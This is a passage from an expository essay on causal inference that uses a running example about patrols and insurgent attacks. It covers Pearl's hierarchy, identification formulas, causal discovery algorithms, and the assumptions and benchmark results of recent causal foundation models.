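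The third rule could instead have insurgents attack unpatrolled hostile districts on a roll of 5 to 10 rather than 1 to 6, and unpatrolled friendly ones on 9 or 10 rather than 1 or 2. The number of faces is the same, so the table and the result of every possible experiment with patrols are also the same. But about 17 of the 21 districts would now have escaped attack if the soldiers had stayed away. Under the original rule, patrols never provoke an attack and sometimes prevent one, whereas under the new rule they provoke many attacks and prevent slightly more.

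### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost all structural causal models, complete information at one of Pearl's levels leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception, just as a dart has zero probability of landing on one exact point named in advance.

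Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention, because every model has a rival that matches all the observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. If some variable in the true model affects another, the rival can have a single hidden variable that sets all the observed variables at once. For example, it could set each district's hostility, patrols and attacks. This rival reproduces the data perfectly, but changing one observed variable in it does nothing to the others.

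If no variable in the true model affects any other, the rival model contains an effect that can't be seen in the observations. In one example, the records show that half of the patients recover, whether or not they are treated. In the rival model, each patient gets two coin flips. Patients are treated if the flips match, and they recover if the first is heads. Patients with tails and then heads would also recover if treated, but they never are, because their flips don't match. Treating everyone would therefore raise recovery from 50% to 75%, though the records show no sign of this. So an effect can exist without a correlation, as well as the reverse.

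In some cases, such as when one variable copies another with no element of chance, experiments can settle every counterfactual question. In other cases, a change like the one to the third die is usually possible. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) showed that any assumption strong enough to support counterfactual conclusions in general from experimental results cannot be verified statistically, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment. This is true even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

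The hierarchy theorem still applies to more powerful learning systems. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that causal models whose functions are neural networks can match any structural causal model at all three levels, and that the theorem holds for them too. A network flexible enough to represent the true model can also represent other models that fit the same data but give different causal answers.

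The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the underlying idea as "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues trace the slogan to a 1989 book and treat their theorem as making it precise. The slogan is misleading if read too strictly, because someone who assumes a few causal arrows, without any numbers attached, can calculate the size of an effect, as the hostility-first calculation shows.

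The theorem rules out learning all causal effects from observational data without any assumptions. It doesn't imply that nobody can learn effects from such data, and its authors warn against taking it as a general impossibility result. It leaves open how strong the assumptions need to be. They may be mild and quite general, like those behind the algorithms that infer part of a causal graph from data.

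Some graphs have implications that data can test. If patrols affected attacks only by making people hostile, patrolled and unpatrolled districts with the same attitude should be attacked equally often. In the table, they aren't. But the reverse chain, in which attacks make people hostile and hostility draws patrols, has the same implication. Bareinboim and colleagues build two opposite chains like these that generate identical data, but changing the variable at a given end affects the variable at the other end in only one of them.

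### How much information is missing

The theorem shows that observational data lack some causal information, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information in bits. Suppose a room has a master switch, 50 small switches that all follow it, and 50 lamps. Each lamp is wired to some of the small switches and lights up only if the master switch and all of those small switches are on. Someone who only watches sees either everything on or everything off, so those two patterns describe the data completely, no matter how long the person watches.

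There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 yes-or-no facts about which small switch feeds which lamp, and the observations contain none of them. If the wiring is random, a learner that can only observe has at most one chance in 2²⁵⁰⁰ of getting it all right. A learner that can intervene can find the wiring with 50 experiments. In each one, it holds a different small switch off and checks which lamps stay dark when the master switch is on. Emadi showed that, in general, the missing information can grow with the square of the number of variables while the description of the observations stays the same length.

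This is a worst case, and real data rarely contain only two patterns. If every combination of values sometimes occurs and the background variables are independent of one another, knowing the causal graph reduces the missing information to a fixed amount, however many variables there are. But if there are hidden common causes, the missing information can still grow in proportion to the number of variables, even when the graph of the observed variables is known.

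A milder version of the lamp problem occurs in ordinary image recognition. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of coloured digits in which the ink's hue varied with the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases, as often as labels based on hue would have.

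More images of the same kind would not have helped, because they never contain the combinations of shape and hue that would distinguish one explanation from another. Editing the images made it possible to certify what a network was responding to, with an average of 13.6 edits per image, provided that the true explanation was among the candidates the researchers had considered. When none of the candidates fit how a network worked, some certificates were wrong without any warning. So even an experimenter with complete control over the inputs relied on an assumption about which explanations were possible.

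### What assumptions buy

Bareinboim and colleagues show that, assuming a causal graph leaves out no common cause of the recorded variables, observational data are enough to calculate the effect of any intervention on those variables. If there are hidden common causes, some effects can still be calculated, but others cannot.

The calculation for the hostility-first model is an example of the back-door formula:

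P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summing over the values of z

Here x is the cause, y the outcome and z whatever the analyst adjusts for. With patrols as x and hostility as z, the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) gives the two conditions under which Pearl's criterion guarantees the formula. First, z must block every back-door path, which is a route through the graph between x and y that begins with an arrow pointing into x. Second, z must not include any consequence of x. The unrecorded roads violate the first condition, and the patrols-first model violates the second.

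In practice the back-door formula rests on the assumption that no unrecorded common cause remains. This assumption can be less demanding than it sounds. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a disease to which some patients have a natural resistance that doctors can't see. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and not to others. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Yet 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so it appears to save lives.

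Nobody recorded resistance, but adjusting for blood pressure still gives exactly 25% and 40%, because blood pressure was the only factor connected with survival that the doctors used in their decisions. The analyst needs to know how the doctors decided, which is a smaller task than listing everything that affects survival. For the same reason, the general might learn more from the officer who assigned the patrols than from another year of records.

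When a common cause is unobserved, a second formula sometimes works. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) discusses the standard example, in which smoking leaves tar in the lungs, tar causes cancer, and an unobserved genetic factor makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The analyst cannot adjust for the genetic factor, but can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately, then combine them.

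In an invented example, half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Among smokers, 30% of those with tar and 20% of those without it get cancer. Among non-smokers, the figures are 15% and 5%. Overall, 29% of smokers and 6% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 23 percentage points. Smoking raises the share of people with tar by 80 points, and tar raises the risk of cancer by 10 points in both groups, so smoking accounts for 0.8 × 10 = 8 points of the gap and the gene accounts for the other 15.

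The general version is the front-door formula, in which z is now the step in between (tar) and x′ runs over the possible values of the cause:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) × [Σ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)], summing over z outside the brackets and over x′ inside them

The front-door formula assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar, that nothing unrecorded affects both smoking and tar, and that, apart from tar's own effect on cancer, any link between the two runs through smoking. Wu and Robeva proved that only the first of these conditions, which are Pearl's, is necessary, and they found a weaker set under which the formula still holds. Even so, front-door problems are probably rare in an insurgency. An analyst might claim that patrols reduce attacks only by seizing weapons, but patrols also put soldiers on the road, where insurgents can shoot at them.

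Economists often rely on a third method, instrumental variables. An instrument is something that shifts the cause, affects the outcome in no other way, and shares no common cause with the outcome. Suppose the army hands out extra fuel by lottery. It patrols 60% of the districts that win the fuel and 40% of the rest, and insurgents attack 34% of the winners and 36% of the rest. The winners' patrol rate is 20 percentage points higher and their attack rate is two points lower, which suggests that a patrol lowers the chance of an attack by ten points. The lottery guarantees that fuel shares no common cause with attacks, but we still have to assume that fuel affects attacks only through patrols. If insurgents ambush fuel trucks, that assumption is false and the method fails.

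The graph of an instrument is also not enough by itself to identify the average effect. The analyst needs a further assumption, for instance that patrols have the same effect in every district. A weaker assumption is that extra fuel never leads a commander to cancel a patrol, but then the ten points apply only to districts where the fuel decided whether there was a patrol. These may not be the districts the general is asking about.

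For other graphs, Pearl devised the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning expressions containing do(x) into ordinary probabilities. As Wu and Robeva explain, these rules are complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the data, a finite number of steps leads to a formula, and a computer can find it. But the procedure needs the whole graph, which researchers rarely know in full. It can also fail to produce a formula because the graph and the data don't determine the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues show this for a case where x and y have one hidden common cause and nothing else is recorded. They construct two models with the same graph and the same data, but setting x to 1 gives a 62.5% chance of the outcome in one model and 25% in the other.

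### Does causal inference need its own language?

Researchers who agree on all this still argue about how to express it. Pearl thinks statistics lacks the vocabulary. He writes that until a few decades ago, scientists could not write an equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain. Probability doesn't supply one, because mud and rain each make the other more likely. With the do-operator, the equation is P(rain | do(mud)) = P(rain).

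The statistician Andrew Gelman is the best-known sceptic. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, a review of Pearl's popular book, Gelman (2019) strongly agrees that there is a division of labour between qualitative models, which give the direction of the arrows, and statistics and machine learning, which estimate the size of the effects. But he doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. One possible worry about do(friendly) in the districts is that an army could make a population friendly by building clinics or by driving out everyone who complained, and these would be unlikely to have the same effect on attacks. In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, Gelman (2012) told Elias Bareinboim that he had no objection to a paper by Bareinboim and Pearl, but found such problems easier to think about with multilevel models, which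 estimate many related groups together.

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, agree with Gelman that no special language is necessary, though they accept that Pearl's is useful. They quote Gelman's complaint that Pearl and his colleagues keep taking statistical problems and "complicating them by wrapping them in a causal structure". They themselves advise writing down a joint probability distribution for every situation of interest, including the one nobody has observed.

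In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches last longer, so a plot of duration against dose slopes upwards even if aspirin works. To find aspirin's effect, they model the observed world, where people choose their own dose, and a second world, where someone assigns it. They assume that headaches are equally severe in both worlds and that the same dose has the same effect on a headache of the same severity. They then calculate the effect using ordinary probability, without a do-operator.

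The method works for the districts too. Let p be probabilities in the world on record and q be probabilities in a world where the army patrols everywhere. In both models, the chance of an attack on a patrolled district with a given attitude is the same in the two worlds. If hostility came first, patrolling everywhere doesn't change it, so q(hostile) = p(hostile) = 0.5 and insurgents attack 30% of districts. If patrols came first, q(hostile) = p(hostile | patrol) = 0.8 and insurgents attack 42%. The records determine p completely, but they don't determine whether q(hostile) is 0.5 or 0.8, because that depends on which way the arrow between patrols and hostility points.

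The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress the need for significant modelling assumptions, and they quote Gelman agreeing with Pearl that "data analysis alone cannot solve any causal problems". They consider the dispute mainly semantic, because Pearl uses "statistical" for methods that deal only with the distribution of the observed data, while many statisticians study what happens when that distribution changes. Pearl later preferred to contrast causal concepts with "associational" ones, which is clearer.

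The choice of language matters for some questions. Suppose a friend took aspirin before an exam, still had a headache, and wonders whether a larger dose would have helped. In a structural causal model, every background variable keeps its value when the dose changes. That makes sense for the friend's weight and age, but less sense for the small manufacturing variations in the tablet she swallowed, since a larger dose would have meant a different tablet. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that an analyst who models two worlds explicitly can decide case by case what to hold fixed. A graph, though, is a compact way to state many assumptions, and a reader who disagrees with one can point to the arrow.

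Many statisticians and medical researchers use another language, potential outcomes, associated with the statistician Donald Rubin. Each district has one outcome with a patrol and one without, and the patrol's effect is the difference between them. As Gendron and colleagues explain, the basic problem is that nobody ever observes both. The assumption behind adjustment is called ignorability here: among districts with the same attitude, which ones got patrols is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without them. The assumption is false in any of these languages if the army follows the good roads and insurgents avoid them.

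An analyst who declines to choose between the models still has to make causal assumptions. A Bayesian, who expresses uncertainty as probabilities and updates them as data arrive, could give the hostility-first model a 70% chance and the patrols-first model 30%. The expected effect of patrols is then 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 14 = −2.8 points. But any set of records is as likely under one model as under the other, so after a million more districts the chances are still 70% and 30%. To change them, the analyst needs a different kind of evidence, such as a villager's account of when people there turned against the army.

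## The view that causes can be learned from data

Someone has to visit a village to collect a villager's account, and the account settles the question only for that village. Researchers in causal discovery hope to need much less of this local knowledge. They accept the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that not every effect can be learned from observational data without assumptions. But they think the assumptions can be general ones that hold for insurgencies, diseases and harvests. An algorithm that relies on such assumptions could draw at least some of the arrows in a causal graph without information about what the variables mean.

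### The Markov condition and faithfulness

Most of these algorithms rely on two assumptions. Under the first, the causal Markov condition, only a variable's effects can give us more information about it once we know its direct causes. Suppose droughts lead to riots only by raising food prices. Droughts and riots are then associated, but among months with the same food price, a drought doesn't change the chance of a riot. The condition can fail if the graph omits a common cause of two of its variables, as it might in a graph of the hundred districts that leaves out the roads.

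Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies. It rules out effects that cancel. In the patrols-first model, patrols directly lower the chance of an attack by 10 points but raise it 24 points by turning people hostile. If patrols raised the share of hostile districts by only 25 points instead of 60, the increase would be 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, and the two effects would cancel. Patrols and attacks would then be independent overall, even though patrols affect attacks in two ways.

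Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that an exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but some cancellations are deliberate. If a commander sends just enough extra patrols to hold attacks steady wherever the threat grows, patrols and attacks will look unrelated in the records because the extra patrols prevent the attacks that the greater threat would have caused.

### The PC algorithm

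The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines described the best-known algorithm of this type, PC (named after Peter and Clark), in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). It can determine the direction of the causal arrows when two independent causes share an effect. Suppose that floods and insurgent roadblocks both close a mountain road, and someone keeps a record for 100 days.

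| Flood | Roadblock | Days | Days with the road closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| No | No | 40 | 0 |

PC begins with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or once it holds some other variables constant, and it records which variables it held constant. Here there was a flood on 10 of the 50 days with a roadblock and on 10 of the 50 days without one, so floods and roadblocks are independent outright, and PC removes the link between them. The road's closure remains associated with both.

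There are four ways to put arrows on the two remaining links. Floods could affect closures, which affect roadblocks, or the reverse, or closures could affect both. In these three graphs, floods and roadblocks would normally be associated overall but independent among days with the same road status. In the table, they are independent overall but associated on closed days. There was a flood on every closed day without a roadblock, but on only 20% of closed days with one. Only the fourth graph, in which floods and roadblocks both affect closures, fits this pattern, and PC has found it without any prior knowledge about roads.

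Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, showed how to extend such a result. Suppose the closure is also linked to food shortages in the valley, and shortages are independent of floods once we know whether the road was open. The arrow must then run from the closure to the shortages. If it ran the other way, the arrows from floods and shortages would meet at the closure, and floods and shortages would become associated once we knew the road's status. Meek proved that three rules of this sort are enough to find every arrow that the independences determine.

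PC also assumes that no common cause is missing from the data. A related algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), drops this assumption and draws weaker conclusions. On the road data, it would still rule out the closure as a cause of floods or roadblocks. It couldn't establish that floods close the road, because heavy rain might cause the floods and separately cause a mudslide that closes the road.

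### PC and the hundred districts

In the district table, every pair of variables is associated, and holding the third constant doesn't change that, so PC keeps all three links. It has no pair of unlinked causes to work from, so it can't draw any arrows. There are six ways to put arrows on the three links without creating a loop, including both the hostility-first and the patrols-first graphs.

These six graphs are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same independences. Meek cites a theorem by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl that makes this easy to check. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same links and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is a variable at which two arrows meet, and it is unshielded if the two causes have no link between them. No test of independence can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, however large the dataset.

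This assumes that the algorithm can distinguish real associations from chance. With only 100 districts, the difference between attacks on 42% of patrolled districts and 28% of the others is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. PC would therefore remove the link between patrols and attacks, then point both remaining arrows at hostility. The resulting graph would show patrols and attacks each making people hostile, and patrols having no effect on attacks. With 1,000 districts and the same percentages, PC would keep all three links but give none of them a direction. There is no good reason to believe the more definite answer from the smaller dataset.

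Meek's method also lets an analyst add knowledge from outside the data, as lists of arrows that the graph must or must not contain. When the graph has few links, a little of this knowledge can orient many of them. If PC finds a chain of ten variables with no colliders, knowing that the first affects the second is enough to orient all the rest. The same amount of knowledge orients fewer links in a graph like that of the districts, where every variable is linked to every other.

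### Why no sample is large enough

Spirtes and Scheines later helped discover a serious limit on such methods. *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), which they wrote with Robins and Wasserman, considers cases where there may be unrecorded common causes. Under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, some algorithms converge on the right answer in any given world as the sample grows. But for every sample size, there are two faithful worlds with different causal effects and practically indistinguishable data, so no sample size guarantees that the error will stay below a chosen bound. How much data is enough depends on which world the data came from, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

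The trouble comes from effects that almost cancel. Suppose patrols lower attacks directly by 10 points and raise them indirectly, through hostility, by 9.9. This doesn't violate faithfulness, but detecting the remaining difference of 0.1 points would take about three million districts. If the indirect effect were 9.99 points, it would take a hundred times as many.

Researchers can restore the guarantee by assuming that no association implied by the graph is very weak. This assumption, called strong faithfulness, is much less plausible than the original one. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (2013), Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues found that a large share of simple linear models violate it even with a moderate number of variables. With dozens of variables, there are many routes from one to another, so there are many chances for effects to nearly cancel somewhere.

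### Arrows from the shape of the noise

PC uses only independences, so it can't tell which of two dependent variables causes the other. Other methods can, by assuming something about how causes produce their effects. In the linear non-Gaussian model (LiNGAM), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise that doesn't follow a bell curve.

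Suppose half of all villages have a market. The number of insurgent raids on a village is 1 if it has a market and 0 if it doesn't, plus noise of 0 or 1 decided by a coin toss. The noise has the same distribution with or without a market. In the other direction, the best straight line for predicting markets from raids gives half a market per raid. It is exactly right for villages with no raids or two, and wrong by half a market, up or down, for villages with one. If raids caused markets, the noise would therefore have to depend on the number of raids. The model assumes that noise doesn't depend on the cause, so it implies that markets cause raids.

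If markets and noise both followed bell curves, the error would be independent of the supposed cause in either direction, so the method could not identify the cause. Additive noise models avoid this problem by assuming a curved relationship instead of a straight one. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues explain in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015) that these models select the direction in which the cause is independent of the leftover noise. For most curves, only the true direction meets this condition, even when the noise follows a bell curve.

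Both methods can go wrong without warning. The wrong direction can look better because of a hidden common cause, errors in recording the cause, or noise that grows with the size of the effect, as it often does for casualty counts. The scale also matters, because taking logarithms of the counts usually makes additive noise non-additive. Neither method suits the district table, in which each variable is a yes or a no.

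### Data from more than one environment

Suppose the army replaces its commander, and the new one patrols 90 of the 100 districts, chosen at random. If hostility comes first, about 50 districts are hostile, as before. If patrols come first, 80% of the patrolled districts and 20% of the others turn hostile, for a total of about 74 (72 + 2). A researcher with records from both commanders can therefore distinguish the two models, which was impossible with the first commander's records alone.

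Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a general method in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (2016). The analyst picks an outcome and gathers data from several environments, such as provinces or years. For each combination of possible causes, the method tests whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in every environment. It returns only the variables that appear in every combination that passes. If the assumptions hold, all of these are real causes with a probability that the analyst sets in advance, such as 95%.

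The main assumption is that the environments differ in ways that don't directly alter the outcome. If the new commander also armed a local militia, attacks would change for a reason unrelated to patrols or hostility. The basic method also needs data on every factor that influences both the outcome and any of its possible causes. If the environments barely differ, the method fails cautiously, since nearly every combination passes and it returns nothing. It doesn't learn causes from passive records alone, because the change of commander works much like an unplanned experiment.

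### Benchmarks that sorting could solve

Because researchers rarely know the true graph behind real data, they have mostly tested their algorithms on simulations. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald discovered that many of these tests were far too easy. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the usual form of a causal graph.)

A typical simulation computes each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. If X has a variance of 1, and Y is X plus noise with a variance of 1, then Y has a variance of 2. If Z is Y plus the same amount of noise, its variance is 3. Sorting these variables by variance therefore gives their causal order. Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple program that sorted variables by variance and regressed each one on those before it. It did about as well as some leading algorithms, and those algorithms did much worse when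 every variable was rescaled to the same variance. In real data, variance depends on the choice of units. Recording a distance in metres rather than kilometres multiplies its variance by a million but doesn't change its place in the causal order.

Many researchers now rescale their simulated data, but Reisach and colleagues themselves found in 2023 that this only partly solves the problem. In many simulations, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can predict also tends to increase along the causal order, and rescaling doesn't change this share. In 2024, Ormaniec and colleagues proposed rescaling each variable during the simulation, before it affects the next one, which largely removes both patterns. Such details matter more now because the newest methods are trained on simulations as well as tested on them.

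### Networks trained on simulated worlds

In an early example of this approach, Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a classifier to tell cause from effect instead of writing down a rule for it. They trained it on many small datasets, each with two variables and a label for which one was the cause. The researchers proved that with enough examples the classifier approaches the best one available to it. But the proof applies only to new pairs that come from the same source as the training examples, which they call the "Mother distribution".

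Causal foundation models apply the same idea to estimating the size of effects. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines them as networks that train on a wide variety of causal problems and then estimate effects in new datasets without further training. They use the transformer architecture, as language models do, but they work from the numbers alone, whereas a language model might propose a causal graph from the names of the variables.

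Training repeats four steps, often millions of times:

1. A program draws a random structural causal model, with its own graph, functions and noise.
2. It generates a table of observational data from that model.
3. It goes back to the model, sets the treatment from outside, and calculates what happens.
4. The network receives the observational table, predicts the result of the intervention, and adjusts its weights to reduce its error.

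Only simulation can provide the third step at the necessary scale, because nobody observes how the same patient does both with and without a drug. Once the network is trained, the user gives it a real table, and it returns an estimate in seconds.

If training works perfectly, the network's answer is a weighted average over simulated worlds:

P(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ P(y | do(t), x, ψ) × P(ψ | D) dψ

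Here t is the treatment, x the features of the case, D the dataset and ψ one simulated world. The weight P(ψ | D) depends on how well that world fits the data and how often the simulator produces worlds like it.

Suppose that, among the simulated worlds that fit the district table, hostility came first in 70% and patrols in 30%. The network would put the attack rate at 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 42 = 33.6% if the army patrolled everywhere, and at 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 28 = 36.4% if it patrolled nowhere. Patrolling everywhere would therefore lower the rate by 2.8 points, as it did for the Bayesian analyst, and data from more districts wouldn't change this estimate. The only difference is that the 70% now comes from the simulator's settings, which someone may have chosen without considering insurgencies.

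### Three models and their assumptions

The first three models differ mainly in which worlds they train on.

| Model | Simulated worlds | What the user has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many different graphs, some with hidden confounders | That reality resembles the mix of simulated worlds |
| CausalPFN | Only worlds where the recorded features are enough for adjustment | That no confounder is missing |
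| CausalFM | Separate sets for back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instruments | Which of the three settings applies |

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a small network for 48 hours on a single graphics card. They tested it on more than 1,000 simulated datasets from six types of causal graph and found that it did about as well as methods that had been given the true graph. In one type, a hidden confounder makes the effect impossible to identify, and the network's predictions for that type were suitably spread out.

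Robertson and colleagues prove that their training gives the best possible approximation to the results of interventions, averaged over the simulated worlds. They stress that this doesn't mean the network can estimate every causal effect, and that its performance depends critically on whether those worlds capture the complexity of real ones. Yes-or-no outcomes pose another problem. In the district example, the network would return 33.6%, and the general couldn't tell whether all the plausible worlds gave that figure or some gave 30% and others 42%.

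Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, used more restrictive training data, in which every world satisfies ignorability, so there are no hidden confounders. They prove that the estimates of a network trained this way converge to the truth as the data grow if, and essentially only if, the effect is identified in every world the simulator can produce, meaning that the observational data determine it.

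Given the district table, with hostility as a recorded feature, a network like this would estimate that patrols cut attacks by about ten points. That is correct if hostility came before the patrols. But its training worlds don't include cases where patrols came first and raise attacks by 14 points, or where the roads explain everything and patrols do nothing. In either case, the network would give the same estimate, and its output would contain no sign of the error.

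*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalFM, which covers some settings with hidden confounders. Ma and colleagues object to the mixture of worlds used to train Do-PFN. They prove that if an effect is identifiable in the user's setting, training on worlds that break the identifying assumptions generally prevents the estimate from converging to the right answer. An analyst who knows the setting therefore has good reason to leave those worlds out, but if the analyst doesn't know it, leaving them out only makes the answer look more certain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the setting takes domain knowledge and that CausalFM automates only the estimation.

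### How well they work

Each of the three papers reports good results and ranks its own model first. Comparisons made outside those papers are less favourable. Stith and colleagues, including Cresswell, who is also an author of CausalPFN, tested all three models on two partly simulated datasets about an American job-training programme, each with a different comparison group. CausalPFN missed the true average effect by 17% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Do-PFN missed it by 88% and 89%, and CausalFM by 94% and 95%, because both returned estimates close to zero. A conventional method that fits one model to the trainees and another to everyone else missed by 28% and 4%. It took half an hour to tune and run, while CausalPFN took 18 seconds.

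CausalPFN's speed is impressive, and so is its accuracy on data it had never trained on. But the benchmark generates people's earnings from their recorded features, so it tests the model only under the condition assumed in its training, that there are no hidden confounders.

Researchers have also begun to find errors that come from the choice of simulated worlds. According to Stith and colleagues, Melnychuk and colleagues found a bias in some of these models and suggested that it arises because the simulated worlds contain too little confounding. Stith and colleagues know of no published research on how good the simulators are. The theory also remains limited. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) reports that earlier models of this kind had at best a proof that their estimates eventually converge, which doesn't establish how large the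 error is likely to be for a dataset of a given size.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, complain that pretraining hides which assumptions a model relies on for a given dataset. Their method describes each case in four ways, for instance by what predicts its treatment or its outcome, and uses the description in which similar cases have the most similar outcomes. This is a sensible way to choose between methods of estimation, and it had the best average rank on three standard benchmarks. But it can't detect causes missing from the data, because all four descriptions use only the recorded variables, and Ma and Wolfinger keep the standard assumption that these are enough.

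Another response is to let users supply some of their own knowledge. Stith and colleagues report that Reuter and colleagues built a model that accepts partial information about which variables affect which, and that this information considerably improved the model's estimates. In the general's case, a date showing that hostility came before the patrols could then rule out the worlds in which the patrols came first.

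### Bounds instead of a single answer

If the data and assumptions allow several answers, a method can return all of them, which is called partial identification. The range for the district table, from a fall of 43 points to a rise of 57, is an example.

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, August 2026) presents a network that learns to return such ranges. Earlier networks could give a spread of answers, but these were not guaranteed to cover every possibility, because the simulator might never produce some of the worlds that fit the data. Bellot and Dhir solve this problem for variables that take a limited number of values.

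Their solution is to sort cases into types. With patrols and attacks as the only variables, there are four types of district: those that insurgents would attack with or without a patrol, those they would never attack, those they would attack only with a patrol and those they would attack only without one. Each district either has a patrol or doesn't, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 combinations. Every causal model in which patrols may affect attacks, whatever its hidden causes, can be described by the share of districts in each combination. A simulator that draws these shares at random, and gives every set of shares some chance of being drawn, therefore leaves no model out.

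Bellot and Dhir prove that, as the amount of data grows, the range of the network's answers converges to the true range. In their tests with 400 cases, the average range was 0.63 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for an older method. The network took 25 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the older method. More data won't shrink the range much further, because the remaining uncertainty is about the causal model, not the sample.

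The network was tested only on pairs of yes-or-no variables, for which the exact formulas are already known. Larger problems may be much harder. An outcome with three yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 256 ways, and one with five can respond in more than four billion.

A range of 100 points is accurate but too wide to help the general decide. Narrowing it requires an added assumption. If we assume that a patrol never provokes an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the range shrinks to between a fall of 43 points and no effect. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the soldiers do on patrol and how the insurgents choose their targets.

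### The same world with different variables

The published tests of these models use different simulated worlds, so it is hard to know whether a model did badly because it lacked information or because the problem was harder. Jung, Seo and colleagues removed this ambiguity in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (September 2026). They generated 40 worlds and kept the people, the outcomes and the true effects the same throughout, changing only which variables they gave the models.

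One version of the data includes the confounder, so the models can adjust for it. Another omits it but includes the step through which the treatment works, as smoking works through tar. A third includes an instrument. A fourth includes two imperfect measurements of the hidden confounder, from which a method called proximal inference can recover the effect.

No causal foundation model had the lowest error in every version. CausalFM did best in the version with the instrument. In the other three, the lowest error came from combining TabPFN, a network trained only to make predictions, with an explicit causal formula such as front-door adjustment. A person specifies each variable's role, the formula determines which predictions are needed, and the network makes them. The comparison is slightly unfair to CausalPFN and Do-PFN, which received the instrument and the imperfect measurements as ordinary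 features because users cannot specify the roles of these variables in either model.

Jung and colleagues then changed the worlds in two ways. When they reversed the direction of the confounding but kept the true effect the same, CausalPFN's estimates changed when they should have stayed the same. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates largely did not change with it. CausalFM made both kinds of error, depending on which variables it was given.

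They also used three real randomised trials, with an outcome recorded before the treatment began. A bonus for finding work can't change what people earned the year before, so the correct estimate is zero. CausalFM had the lowest error in one trial. In the other two, the lowest error came from TabPFN combined with a simple method that uses the treatment as just another feature. These wins deserve some suspicion, because a model that tends to estimate effects near zero will do well whenever there is no effect. In the job-training comparison by Stith and colleagues, CausalFM's estimates were close to zero even though the true effect was not, and so were some of those from a version of the simple method.

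## The view that explaining action means understanding reasons

Methods for learning causes from data all start with a table in which someone has already decided what counts as a patrol, an attack or a hostile population. Even with a perfect estimate of the effect of patrols, the general would not know why the insurgents attacked the districts they did. They may have wanted the soldiers' weapons, or the governor may have hanged their cousins. According to a long tradition in philosophy, history and the social sciences, an answer like this differs from an explanation of why a bridge fell, because it shows what made the act seem worth doing to the people who did it.

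According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most philosophers distinguish between reasons that a well-informed, impartial observer would see as favouring an action and reasons that the person acting takes to favour it. Suppose a commander attacks a base because he believes half the garrison has left, when nobody has. The observer would have advised against the attack, but the commander's belief still explains it.

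People also respond to things that are not their reasons. In an example from Sandis, an advertisement showing beautiful people on a yacht moves someone to buy a bottle of rum, though the buyer's reason is that the rum will be good. A model trained on sales records could detect the effect of the advertisement without containing any information about the buyer's reason.

### Actions and their descriptions

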